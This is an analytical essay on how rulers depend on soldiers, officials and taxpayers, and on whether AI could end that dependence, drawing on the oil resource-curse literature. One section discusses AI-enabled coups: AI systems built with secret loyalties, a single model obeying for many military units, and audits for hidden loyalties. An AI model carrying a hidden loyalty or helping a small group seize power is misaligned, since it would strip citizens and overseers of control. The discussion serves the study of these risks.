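In Tunisia in January 2011, police killed many protesters before the security forces split. On January 14, the head of a police antiterrorism unit, acting without orders, detained relatives of President Ben Ali's wife at the airport, and Ben Ali left the country that evening. A widely repeated story that the army's commander refused an order to shoot is disputed. In Egypt, the army announced on January 31 that it would not use force against the protesters, and President Mubarak resigned eleven days later.

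Egypt also shows that forces that refuse orders in one crisis may obey them in the next. In 2013 the army removed Mubarak's elected successor. That August, security forces killed more than 800 people in one day while clearing a protest camp in Cairo. Egypt still had conscription, and many of its riot police were conscripts. The generals had accepted Mubarak's fall but would not let their opponents return to power.

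A single soldier who refuses an order, like a worker who strikes, has little leverage if someone else will do the job. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other officers led the army into the city.

Bahrain's rulers had prepared for the possibility that soldiers and police would refuse orders. Most of the country's citizens are Shia Muslims, but the royal family is Sunni. The police and army took few Shia and recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. When large protests began in February 2011, these forces shot at the crowds, and no sizable unit changed sides. In March, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police arrived to support the government, which then cleared the protesters from the capital. Workers had also gone on strike, and an official inquiry later found that more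 than 4,000 people had been dismissed from their jobs.

Bahrain still depended on people to use force, but it chose people who had little reason to refuse. Pakistani police were unlikely to have relatives among the protesters. Their jobs, homes and perhaps citizenship came from the royal family, and they might have lost all of these if it fell. Migrants under the Gulf's sponsorship system depend on their employers in much the same way.

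The foreign recruits' effect is hard to judge because Bahrain doesn't publish their numbers, local Sunnis in the forces also stayed loyal, and Saudi support made a mutiny far more dangerous. Even so, the case shows that a ruler can lose the consent of most citizens and keep control, as long as the security forces come from elsewhere.

### Armies and offices without people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without this kind of cooperation. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state or the head of an AI company would need to win over far fewer people. The systems might be loyal to a leader instead of the law. Someone might also build a secret loyalty into systems that a government then adopted without knowing about it. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to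 themselves and use it to outmaneuver everyone else.

Armies are a long way from doing without people. Drones transformed the war in Ukraine after 2022, yet both sides needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. But controlling a capital takes fewer people than fighting a war. The authorities in Leipzig had a force of about 8,000, and machines might replace one that size long before they could replace an army.

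In *Tearing at the Seams* (2026), von Knebel reviews research on why democracies arose and why they last. Von Knebel concludes that automated armies would end the exchange of votes for military service, but treats the automation of ordinary work and rising inequality as greater threats. That ranking seems reasonable because the evidence on mass armies concerns how men got the vote, and Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription helps democracies survive. Von Knebel acknowledges that this research relies on small samples in which many things changed together. The review also suggests that drones may spread to rebels, which could give governments a new reason to keep their citizens content but would make everyone less safe.

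Much of what officials do is easier to automate than soldiering because it happens at a desk. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect that sufficiently capable AI systems could act as "artificial bureaucrats" that exercise judgment in complex cases. This could make government fairer. For example, the US tax agency's automated audits pick out low-income families partly because crude software can check their simple returns, and Black single mothers are among those hit hardest. Better systems could consider people's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

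The danger is that far fewer people would have a say in how the government applied its rules. Today, a minister's instruction may pass through thousands of officials who have some discretion over what to do with it. In what Bullock and colleagues call a system-level bureaucracy, few or no officials handle individual cases, so whoever controls the software controls all the decisions. Enforcement could also become much stricter. In 2022, US regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, which human drivers often do without getting a ticket.

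Bullock and colleagues hope that AI would reduce principal-agent problems, where the people who carry out a policy don't do what those in charge want. That would help if a tax office were ignoring the law. But a policeman who refuses to fire on a crowd is also a principal-agent problem, and software designed to eliminate the first kind of disobedience could easily eliminate the second. Courts can jail an official for following a criminal order, but nobody knows how to punish an AI system in a way that would deter it.

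All of this could happen without a coup. Hadshar told Qureshi that she doesn't expect the United States to take away people's right to vote. In her scenario, elections continue, but political parties use biased AI systems to help choose the candidates, who compete to offer the most generous handouts. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and what to invest in. Many people who could object to such a plan today, from party workers to civil servants, would no longer be involved.

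### AI systems that refuse

AI systems might be better than people at refusing unlawful orders. They have no families to threaten or pensions to lose, and developers can test their responses to such orders thousands of times in advance. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The document doesn't fully apply to some of the company's specialized models, though, and it works only if training makes the models follow it.

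Whoever controls an AI model's training can also remove its tendency to refuse orders, in every copy at once. Suppose a plan to seize power needs twenty army units, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all twenty obey is only about 12 percent. If one AI model runs all twenty units, it in effect makes a single decision, so with the same 10 percent chance of refusal, the plan has a 90 percent chance of going ahead. Real soldiers watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, but a plan that needs many different people still has more ways to fail.

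Unlawful orders may also be hard for an AI system to identify. People who seize power usually claim to be defending the constitution or responding to an emergency, and a system that had no information except what its operator gave it might accept that claim. But a system that refused orders too readily could stop an elected government from dealing with a real emergency.

Machines would probably still need human technicians for years, and those technicians could switch them off. But a ruler would need far fewer technicians than soldiers and could choose them for their loyalty, as Bahrain chose its police. The technicians might not know what the systems they maintained were doing, and a coup could be over before they found out.

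Rival agencies offer more protection if they use different AI systems. In the same example, if five independently trained models ran the twenty units, the chance that every unit obeyed would fall from 90 to 59 percent. It would fall by much less if the models shared a flaw or the same company had trained them all. Hadshar favors giving several branches of government access to the best AI, which would extend the old safeguard of dividing control over force.

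She also sees a downside to auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. An audit could prevent a company from using its systems to stage a coup, but it could also expose a hidden mechanism that a well-meaning company had built in to disable the systems if a government tried to use them to seize power. East Germany's leaders couldn't run a check like that on the conscripts in Leipzig, and they couldn't be sure that the conscripts would fire.

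## How oil income frees a government from its people, and whether AI income would

A ruler who doubts the army's loyalty can raise its pay. If taxes fund the raise, the ruler has to worry that taxpayers will hide their income, stop working or ask for something in return. A ruler who pays with oil money doesn't have that worry. Political scientists have proposed several ways oil income could make a government less answerable to its people, but each depends on at least one step that may fail.

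### What oil money can buy

The best-known explanation is that people who pay little or no tax to an oil-funded government have less reason to ask where the money goes. The idea comes from the history of England and France, where many historians think demands for representation arose when kings tried to raise more tax. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) cites Middle Eastern cases that seem to fit. After the discovery of oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants. In Jordan, foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s, and pressure for political representation grew.

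The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who pay tax will demand a say in government. John Waterbury, another scholar of the Middle East, found little evidence of this there in any period. Harsh taxes led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but not to pressure for democracy. This makes sense if people need bargaining power to win a parliament, because peasants have little of it when the tax collector can simply take their grain.

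Oil money can also buy consent, through government jobs, subsidies and favors. Any autocrat can try this, but oil states have unusually large budgets for it. Ross cites studies that make this argument about Saudi Arabia and Libya, and about Mexico, where the 1970s oil boom may have prolonged one-party rule. People under such a government may be quite well off. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The mistake matters because a government that buys consent has a reason to spend money on its people, even if it never lets them vote.

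Consent bought with oil income may not last, however. The shah of Iran had plenty of oil money and still lost power in 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, whom Smith and Waldner quote, argued that he fell partly because he "did not rule through, or in alliance with, any independent social class". He had few allies when he needed them because oil income had let him rule without them.

A third use of the money is to keep people from organizing. Barrington Moore argued that a middle class independent of the state helped bring democracy to England and France. Where most contracts and jobs come from the government, business owners have good reason not to offend it. Scholars disagree about whether oil governments do this deliberately. Ruth First saw no consistent policy against an independent business class in Libya, though state companies and foreign capital limited its growth. Kiren Chaudhry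 argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions and created obedient ones. Either way, the money fails to prevent organizing if some groups have their own funds and meeting places, as Iran's mosques and bazaar merchants did.

Ross groups these three explanations as the "rentier effect". He also describes a "repression effect": people in oil states may want democracy as much as anyone, but their governments can afford more soldiers and police. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s paid for a larger army and a special presidential guard. A big army isn't always a sign of repression, though. Finding oil where an ethnic minority lives can start a conflict, and the government may build up its army to fight it. Paying soldiers also doesn't guarantee that they will shoot when ordered.

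Through the "modernization effect," oil can hold back democracy without the government doing anything. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic growth leads to democracy because education makes people better at organizing, and skilled jobs in industry and services get them used to thinking for themselves and make them harder for elites to ignore. Oil can make a country rich without moving many people into such jobs. But oil governments can pay for universities and offices, and Ross found only weak evidence that oil keeps people out of skilled work. AI would affect people who already have skilled jobs. Accountants who lost their jobs would still know how to run a campaign, but their children might never learn how.

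All these explanations concern what rulers can afford. A later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013), describes another possibility. Oil may make rulers keener to stay in office because whoever holds office controls the money, so they invest more in keeping their jobs. But having more money to control also attracts more rivals. Ross reports that scholars still disagree about which mechanism matters most.

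### How many supporters a leader needs

*Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, offers a more precise theory, in which every leader has a winning coalition. These are the supporters the leader can't do without, and they come from a larger pool of people who have some say in who leads. Under a directly elected president, the pool is roughly all adults and the coalition is half of them. In a military junta, both may be a few officers.

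Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of money to spend. The leader could give 100 supporters 10 each, which may be enough to keep them loyal. With a million supporters, each would get only a thousandth of a unit, so the leader does better to spend the money on things everyone can use, such as roads or national defense.

Members of a small coalition also stay loyal because they would probably lose their place under a new leader. In the model, a new leader soon drops the people who helped in the takeover and brings in personal favorites. If the coalition has 100 members from a pool of 10,000, a supporter who defects to a challenger has only a 1 percent chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. In the presidential system the chance is 50 percent, and anyone left out loses little because most of the benefits go to everybody.

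Leaders also have to prevent revolts. They can make people better off, or take away what helps them organize, such as a free press, freedom of assembly and easy communication. But people who can't communicate also do less business, so censorship reduces tax revenue. A leader with what Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call "free resources", mainly oil and foreign aid, loses much less revenue by censoring.

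Such a leader still has to compensate the coalition for its own lost freedoms, which costs less when the coalition is small. Once those freedoms are gone, its members may accept an even smaller coalition. So free revenue makes it easier for a leader who already has few supporters to manage with fewer, though it doesn't directly reduce the number a leader needs.

The theory gives less reason to expect a working democracy to decay. Its leaders start with a large coalition, so public benefits are a less expensive way to stay in office than favors for a few insiders. AI might change this by shrinking the coalition. Governments use oil money to pay soldiers and officials for their support, but AI could do those jobs instead. Censorship would also do less economic damage in an automated economy, because a government could stop people from communicating while its AI systems kept exchanging data.

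### What a school earns the treasury

Drago and Laine go further in The Intelligence Curse, saying that oil states have no incentive to invest in people because "Building better schools doesn't earn them more money." But having oil doesn't mean that a state has no such incentive.

Suppose a country's citizens produce 1,000 a year and the government takes 30 percent, or 300. Schools that cost 50 a year would raise output by 20 percent, to 1,200, and tax revenue by 60. A ruler who cared only about money would build the schools and keep the profit of 10. If the country then finds oil worth 300 a year, the ruler becomes about twice as rich, but the schools still cost 50 and bring in 60, so the ruler has the same financial reason to fund them. Oil could even lead to more schools, because pupils take years to become taxpayers and a poor government may be unable to wait.

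The same is true in the formal model that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, use. Leaving out the notation for time, government revenue is

revenue = R + N × r × f(g)

where R is free income such as oil, N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each taxpayer produces when the government provides an amount g of public goods. Providing more g raises the second term by the same amount whether R is zero or enormous.

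The argument needs a further premise to explain why oil would stop a ruler from building schools. It could be that the ruler fears an educated public. Suppose schooling raises the chance of a successful revolt by 2 percentage points a year, and a ruler who is overthrown loses that year's income. Without oil, the ruler compares a safe income of 300 with a 98 percent chance of 310, which is worth about 304 on average, and builds the schools. With oil, the choice is between a safe 600 and a 98 percent chance of 610, which is worth about 598, so the ruler doesn't build them, because the same added risk of revolt now threatens a larger income.

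In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, public goods make a revolt more likely to succeed. But the public goods they emphasize are free speech, a free press and the right to assemble, and a ruler could censor newspapers while still teaching children engineering.

Low taxes would also explain it. If the ruler uses the oil money to cut the tax rate to 10 percent, the schools bring in only 20 and lose money, as they would in this example at any rate below 25 percent. The Gulf monarchies don't yet collect a personal income tax, so their treasuries get little of what schooling adds to their citizens' pay. Or the ruler may already have enough money and not think another 10 is worth the trouble of running schools and collecting taxes.

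AI could remove the return on schooling even if none of these premises holds. If automation cuts what citizens produce from 1,000 to 100, the same schooling adds 20 to output and 6 to revenue but still costs 50.

| Situation | Citizens' output without schooling | Tax rate | Other income | Cost of schooling | Extra tax from schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 1,000 | 30% | 0 | 50 | 60 |
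| Oil | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 50 | 60 |
| Oil and low taxes | 1,000 | 10% | 300 | 50 | 20 |
| Automation | 100 | 30% | Any amount | 50 | 6 |

With a 30 percent tax, the schools stop paying for themselves once citizens' output falls by a sixth, to about 833, well before people stop working.

This result depends on people earning less. If total wages hold up, as they do in Restrepo's model, schooling may still bring in 60 however much the government collects from AI, and AI income would then be just like oil income. But AI could also make schooling less useful. If any adult could do a job by following AI instructions through an earpiece, schooling might raise output by only 5 percent. On output of 1,000, that would bring in 15 in tax. AI tutors might also make schooling cheaper. If it cost 5, it would be worth funding even for a return of 6.

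Governments also build schools that don't pay for themselves. Drago and Laine accept that parents may want human teachers, but argue that nobody will have an incentive to fund the schools. Parents who can vote might insist on the funding anyway. British governments, for example, keep raising state pensions, which earn the treasury next to nothing.

### How AI income differs from oil income

Drago and Laine think that AI will be worse than oil because AI won't run out. Oil states know that their oil will eventually run out or lose its buyers, so they have a reason to develop other industries, which need workers. Saudi Arabia has been trying to do this. A government living on AI income would have less reason to diversify.

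But the income can disappear even if the resource doesn't. By 1900 nitrate and iodine supplied half of the Chilean government's revenue, according to a history that Drago and Laine's side quotes in the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*. German chemists then learned to make nitrates from air, and Chile's nitrate income collapsed even though its desert still held plenty of nitrate. AI income may be even less secure. An oil well can produce for decades, whereas an AI company has to keep buying chips and training new models because its rivals do.

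An AI company earns rent only if customers can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes the extreme case, where switching is effortless and providers cut prices until none earns a surplus. Switching is harder in practice, but many customers can fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. Such a model can force other companies to lower their prices even if few of their customers leave. On this account, basic AI is likely to become a cheap commodity, and companies will keep higher profits only where they control something else that customers need.

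So the rent may move rather than disappear. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares R1's release in January 2025 with that of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 to rival the best models. It argues that competition from open-weight models mostly shifts rents between parts of the AI industry, though companies that sell only the part that has become cheap can lose heavily. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to do very well. If they are right, a government that owned the land and power stations could fund itself from the rent on them even if the models were free.

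But competition wouldn't make people necessary again. Accountants would find it even harder to compete with AI sold at cost, and the schools would still bring in only 6. The government would have less AI rent to live on and fewer wages to tax. It wouldn't be free of its people the way an oil state is, but it would be too poor to do much for them.

In most oil states the government owns the oil, while companies own most of the leading AI systems. Ownership made a difference with oil. Foreign companies took much of the profit until governments nationalized their oil industries in the 1970s, and Ross and Jørgen Andersen have argued that oil became a serious obstacle to democracy only after nationalization. Ross also cites a study of five former Soviet states that concluded oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry.

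This is mildly reassuring, since a government that has to tax AI companies still needs laws, courts and competent inspectors. But the taxpayers would be few and mobile. Irwin and colleagues point out that a technology company's software and patents, unlike an oilfield, can be transferred to an affiliate in a low-tax country.

Private ownership of AI could also make the rich more hostile to democracy. Thad Dunning argues, in Ross's account, that oil can help democracy in very unequal countries, because a government with oil money has less need to tax private fortunes, so the rich have less to fear from voters. With AI, the rents would themselves be private fortunes, which voters without jobs would want to tax.

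Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, and say the curse is taking hold when tax systems start to look more like those of the oil states. They report that company taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. But Norway is a healthy democracy, so the share of revenue alone can't show that the curse has taken hold.

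Most countries would have to buy their AI from abroad. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) notes that AI rents are likely to move easily across borders, and that countries differ greatly in how much of these rents they can tax or own. A country that imports AI could lose tax revenue without gaining any AI rents to replace it. In the schooling example, its tax revenue would fall from 300 to 30.

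Irwin and colleagues propose to help such countries with a tax on AI use, collected in the customer's country rather than the company's. At the 10 percent rate they use as an illustration, replacing the lost 270 would take 2,700 of AI sales, nearly three times what the citizens used to produce. The tax would also exempt what businesses buy for their own use. It could still help, but the country would need something to sell in return for the AI.

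Some countries could earn money from AI by selling land and electricity. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the current enthusiasm for "sovereign AI", meaning AI infrastructure that a country regards as its own, with earlier struggles over oil. Companies provide the computing equipment, and countries open up their land and resources. The chipmaker NVIDIA, for example, has lobbied Japan's government to generate more power. Hosting data centers could bring in money much as the Suez Canal does for Egypt, and foreign aid could make up some of the rest. A government can get both kinds of income without much work from its citizens, so a country could develop the politics of a rentier state even if it earned very little this way.

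Oil income can replace only the taxes citizens pay, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also reduce a state's need for people in its security forces and legal system. This is the best reason to think AI could free a government from its people more completely than oil has, and it applies even if AI earns no rent.

**Use by citizens.** Many people can use AI to start a business or check the government's accounts, which hardly anyone can do with an oil well. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count from August 2026 of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. In July 2026 a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source groups argued that open weights help customers keep control of the capabilities they build. Widespread access to AI could make it harder for a government to keep people from organizing.

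A free copy of an AI model may not give people an income, because nobody can charge much for a model that everyone can download. Running one also takes equipment, which *Token Economics for LLM Agents* estimates costs about $15,000 a month for a business using one of Meta's older open models at moderate scale. A share of the chips, power stations or land would be worth more to most people than a free copy of the software.

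### Replies to Drago and Laine

One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that its scenario seems to require AI to stop improving after it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous. AI that could run the whole economy, the reader argued, could also run the companies that can make weapons. Drago and Laine agree that such AI would be dangerous and expect it to keep improving, which wouldn't bring the jobs back. They also accept that people's loss of economic power would never matter if uncontrolled AI killed everyone in 2027, but they think the problem is worth working on because that may not happen.

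Another reader thought that economic incentives work too slowly to be the main danger, and that people are more likely to lose control through coups, propaganda or lobbying that AI makes easier. The authors reply that incentives are often slow, but rapid AI progress could bring a great deal of change within a few years. They add that coups and lobbying get easier as people lose their economic role. The second reply is stronger, because the general strike against the Kapp coup couldn't have shut Berlin down if machines had been running the city.

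AI may well make it cheaper to look after people, so that a few generous owners or a modest tax would be enough, but cheap help isn't always reliable. Child poverty in the United States fell by almost half in 2021, partly because of a larger tax credit for parents. Congress let the increase lapse even though most of those parents could vote and the economy still needed their work, and the child poverty rate more than doubled the next year.

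Some critics doubt the resource curse itself. Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which by their figures has over $24 trillion in untapped minerals and nearly three-quarters of its people living on less than $2.15 a day. A reader replied that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much. The reader is right, and untapped minerals don't fund a government anyway.

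The defense in the same discussion relies on political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions, so countries that depend on the same export come to resemble one another. Another example is nineteenth-century Peru, which depended on exports of guano, the seabird droppings that European farmers used as fertilizer. A British observer complained that Peruvians had abolished other taxes as if the income would last forever. But Karl made an exception for countries that had built a strong state before the exports began. The United States and China, where most leading AI companies are based, both did so long before anyone earned money from AI.

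## What studies of oil, taxes and accountability found

Karl drew on a handful of oil exporters, including Venezuela, Iran and Nigeria. A few examples can't show how oil affects government, because oil states often share other traits. Saudi Arabia is an oil-rich autocracy, but it is also a monarchy in a region where most countries without oil have been autocracies too. To judge oil's effect on a country, researchers need a good estimate of how it would have been governed without oil.

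### A comparison of 113 countries

Ross tested the claim in 2001 with data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by the value of its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He asked whether countries that relied more on oil were less democratic five years later, adjusting for average income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been to begin with.

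When reliance on oil rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries differ), democracy scores fell by 0.49 points over five years. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, where fuel exports were about 45 percent of GDP, would lose 1.5 points.

The predicted loss is larger in poor countries. Ross considers a country of 20 million people that finds oil worth $10 billion a year. If its average income was $800 before the discovery, it would lose 0.93 points in five years, but if its average income was $8,000, it would lose only 0.16. Much of this difference arises because the new oil makes up well over a third of the poorer country's economy but about 6 percent of the richer one's. Income from AI could make up far more than 6 percent of a rich country's economy, so rich democracies can take only limited reassurance from the smaller figure.

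Comparisons like this can mislead if they leave out something that affects both oil and democracy, known as an omitted variable. Geography may be one. When Ross accounted for whether a country was on the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60 percent. By that estimate, Kuwait's oil lowers its democracy score by about 0.6 points, while being on the peninsula lowers it by 3.7. But most of the peninsula's states rely heavily on oil, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically.

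Dictatorship may also cause reliance on oil, rather than result from it. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of oil and produces $40 billion of other things, so oil makes up 20 percent of its economy. A dictator then takes power and frightens off investors, and other production falls to $10 billion. Oil now makes up half the economy, although oil exports have not changed. Heavy reliance on oil would appear alongside dictatorship in the data, even though the dictatorship caused the reliance. *Oil and Democracy*, a 2016 article, makes this kind of problem central to its case against the conventional view that oil wealth leads to authoritarian rule.

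Later researchers therefore often measure the value of oil produced per person, which doesn't rise when the rest of the economy shrinks. But this doesn't fully solve the problem, because rich democracies invest more in finding and extracting oil. Democracy may then increase oil production, which could hide any harm oil does to democracy.

Missing data also limited Ross's study, which could use only 2,183 of a possible 3,752 country-years. Dictatorships are more likely to have gaps in their data, so a study that drops incomplete cases may overrepresent democracies.

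### Following each country over time

Researchers can account for lasting differences between countries by comparing each country with itself over time. If Venezuela becomes less democratic as its oil income rises, its colonial history can't be the explanation, because that hasn't changed. The statistical tool for this is country fixed effects, which remove whatever is constant about each country.

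When Ross compared each country with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, as he reported in a footnote. Of the other influences he tested, only income and the country's earlier level of democracy remained significant. This weakens his main result, though it doesn't show that oil is harmless. A country's reliance on oil may change little in 27 years, so this comparison leaves much less evidence to work with.

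Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used a much longer record, going back to 1800 for some measures. They first plotted resource income against democracy scores for each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. When resource income was higher, democracy scores tended to be lower in 8 countries and higher in 19. They saw no clear pattern in the other 26.

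They also analyzed data from all 163 countries together, covering 1800 to 2006, with fixed effects and controls for income, population, civil war and the spread of democracy from neighboring countries. Higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no general resource curse and that resources might even be a blessing.

### What changed around 1980

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and argued that the oil curse was recent and that analyzing two centuries together had hidden it. Before 1918, no country produced $100 of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars. Four countries did in 1949 and 49 did in 2006, so most of the record provides no evidence about oil's effects.

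Andersen and Ross also cite an estimate that nationalization raised governments' share of oil profits from half in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil weakens accountability by giving governments money, the effect should be strongest after that increase.

Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. If only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil producers, the others became democracies five times as often.

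Andersen and Ross also object to judging oil states only by their own past. Many of those states became more democratic after the 1970s, but more slowly than the rest of the world, so comparing them only with their earlier selves makes oil look harmless. In an invented example, oil states rise from 20 to 30 on a 100-point democracy scale while other countries rise from 40 to 65. If the oil states would otherwise have gained 25 points too, oil has lowered their score by 15 points.

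It is uncertain whether the oil-rich countries would have kept pace with the others without oil. Andersen and Ross find it hard to name anything else that could have made the two groups diverge after the 1970s. Region is one possibility, since the new democracies of the 1980s and 1990s were mostly in Latin America, eastern Europe, Africa and Asia. Jordan and Morocco have little oil, yet they too remained monarchies in which the king held most of the power.

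The size of the effect also depends heavily on when the change is assumed to have happened. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, which includes fixed effects, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowers democracy over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. They couldn't reliably date nationalization in each country because governments often took five or ten years to gain control. They say they can't prove that nationalization caused the change.

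Even with the 1984 date, they calculate that oil explains only about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries. A country's oil income is therefore a poor predictor of how its politics will develop.

Andersen and Ross cite other studies that found oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. So most of the oil evidence bears only weakly on premise 5, because it concerns countries that had little accountability to lose.

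### The monarchies that disappeared

Ross's figures for the peninsula suggest that a few Gulf states may account for much of the apparent curse. Smith and Waldner argue that even these states' record is misleading because of survivorship bias, which arises when researchers can study only the cases that survived and the factor they are studying affected which ones did.

Arabia once had many more small monarchies. Saudi forces conquered the kingdom of Hejaz in 1925, and the sultanates of the Hadhramaut became part of South Yemen in 1967. The ruling families of Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar kept their thrones, and their territories became independent states. If oil helped small monarchies like these survive, a list of today's countries includes the monarchies that had oil and leaves out many that didn't.

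This could be misleading. Suppose a region has ten small monarchies, all autocratic, and five of them have oil. Another ten countries have no oil, and two of those are autocratic.

| | Autocracies among countries with oil | Autocracies among countries without oil |
|---|---|---|
| All the monarchies survive | 5 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
| Only monarchies with oil survive | 5 of 5 | 2 of 10 |

Suppose oil makes no difference to how any of these monarchies is governed. If they all survived, a researcher could find this out by comparing the five that have oil with the five that don't. Once the monarchies without oil have gone, the researcher has to compare the oil monarchies with countries that were never like them, and oil looks more harmful than it would have in the first comparison.

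Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, conclude that oil has a negligible effect on how long autocracies last after correcting for survivorship bias. Their correction depends on a particular account of how Arabian states became independent, for which they offer historical evidence. But Britain had begun protecting several Gulf rulers decades before anyone found oil there, so oil can't be the only reason those rulers survived.

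Waldner and Smith say this history applies only to the Arabian Peninsula. *Colonial origins of the resource curse*, however, argues for a similar link in Brunei, a small oil-rich sultanate on Borneo. In 1963 neighboring Sarawak and North Borneo joined the new state of Malaysia, but Brunei stayed out, partly because the sultan didn't want to share its oil revenue.

If Waldner and Smith are right, oil helped these monarchies survive by protecting them from their neighbors. Their survival would then be weak evidence that oil freed them from depending on their own people.

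Smith and Waldner find very different results outside Arabia. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy before stalling, and some then became less democratic. Southeast Asia's producers are divided between new democracies and lasting dictatorships. In some regions, oil seems to have helped new democracies survive, perhaps because governments could satisfy more people without raising taxes.

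If oil stabilizes whatever regime is in place, that would explain both the durable monarchies and democracies. It would also be better news for today's democracies than premise 5. But this effect may not carry over to AI, which could replace officials and soldiers as well as taxes.

### Cheap oil and new discoveries

A barrel of oil from deep under the sea may cost nearly as much to produce as it sells for, leaving little rent for a government to spend. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, used data on more than 3,800 major oil fields between 1980 and 2012 to estimate how hard each country's oil was to extract. Where extraction was easy, more oil was associated with less democracy. This link disappeared as extraction got harder, and where extraction was hardest, more oil may even have been associated with slightly more democracy.

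One would expect this if easy money does the harm. It also suggests that AI companies' profits matter more than their sales, since a government can't fund itself with revenue that the companies spend on chips. But some of the world's cheapest oil is in the Gulf, so Brooks and Kurtz may partly be measuring the same monarchies again.

New oil discoveries make it easier to compare a country before and after it had oil. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013), the economist Brock Smith studied countries that had not been rich in resources before making a major discovery after 1950. He compared them over time with other countries and with synthetic controls, which are weighted mixtures of other countries that stand in for the one that made the discovery. If the mixture closely matches the country before the discovery, a later gap between them may be due to the discovery.

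Average incomes rose after extraction began and stayed higher. Education improved and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions got worse. So people can gain a good deal from a resource while losing some control over their government. *Natural Resources, State Ownership, and Economic Development* (Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc, 2023) also found higher incomes and less poverty in resource-rich countries, though it compared countries and did not track changes after discoveries.

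Brock Smith's results on education and infant deaths are evidence against Drago and Laine's claim that oil states have no incentive to invest in people. The results may not apply to AI, because AI could also reduce what educated people earn.

The evidence on education is mixed, though. In a meta-analysis, *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) suggested that oil may harm democracy indirectly by harming education. He found no sign that oil harmed democracy by holding back incomes or the growth of cities. Brock Smith's design is better suited to showing how a discovery affects schools, while Ahmadov's covers more of the research.

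Ahmadov combined 29 studies and found a nontrivial link between oil and less democracy. The link varied considerably between regions and between countries with different institutions. Combining studies reduces the effect of chance errors, but it can't remove a bias that most of them share. For example, if they all include Qatar and leave out monarchies that no longer exist, their average will be biased in the same way.

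Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, doubts that it is useful to estimate oil's average effect on politics worldwide. Oil can affect politics in several ways, some harmful and some helpful, and which ones matter depends on the country. If oil kept ten dictators in power and saved ten democracies from collapse, its average effect might be zero even though it had changed the history of twenty countries. Herb recommends careful studies of individual countries, although in these it is again hard to know what would have happened without the oil.

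Swenson and Schmoll studied Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, and found that oil had not fundamentally changed its politics in the ways the resource curse theory would predict. But Guyana has had only a few years of oil income, so a gradual loss of accountability might not show yet.

### Windfalls in Brazilian and Colombian towns

Towns in the same country share a constitution, a currency and a national government, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. Researchers can also use them to study what extra money does in a working democracy.

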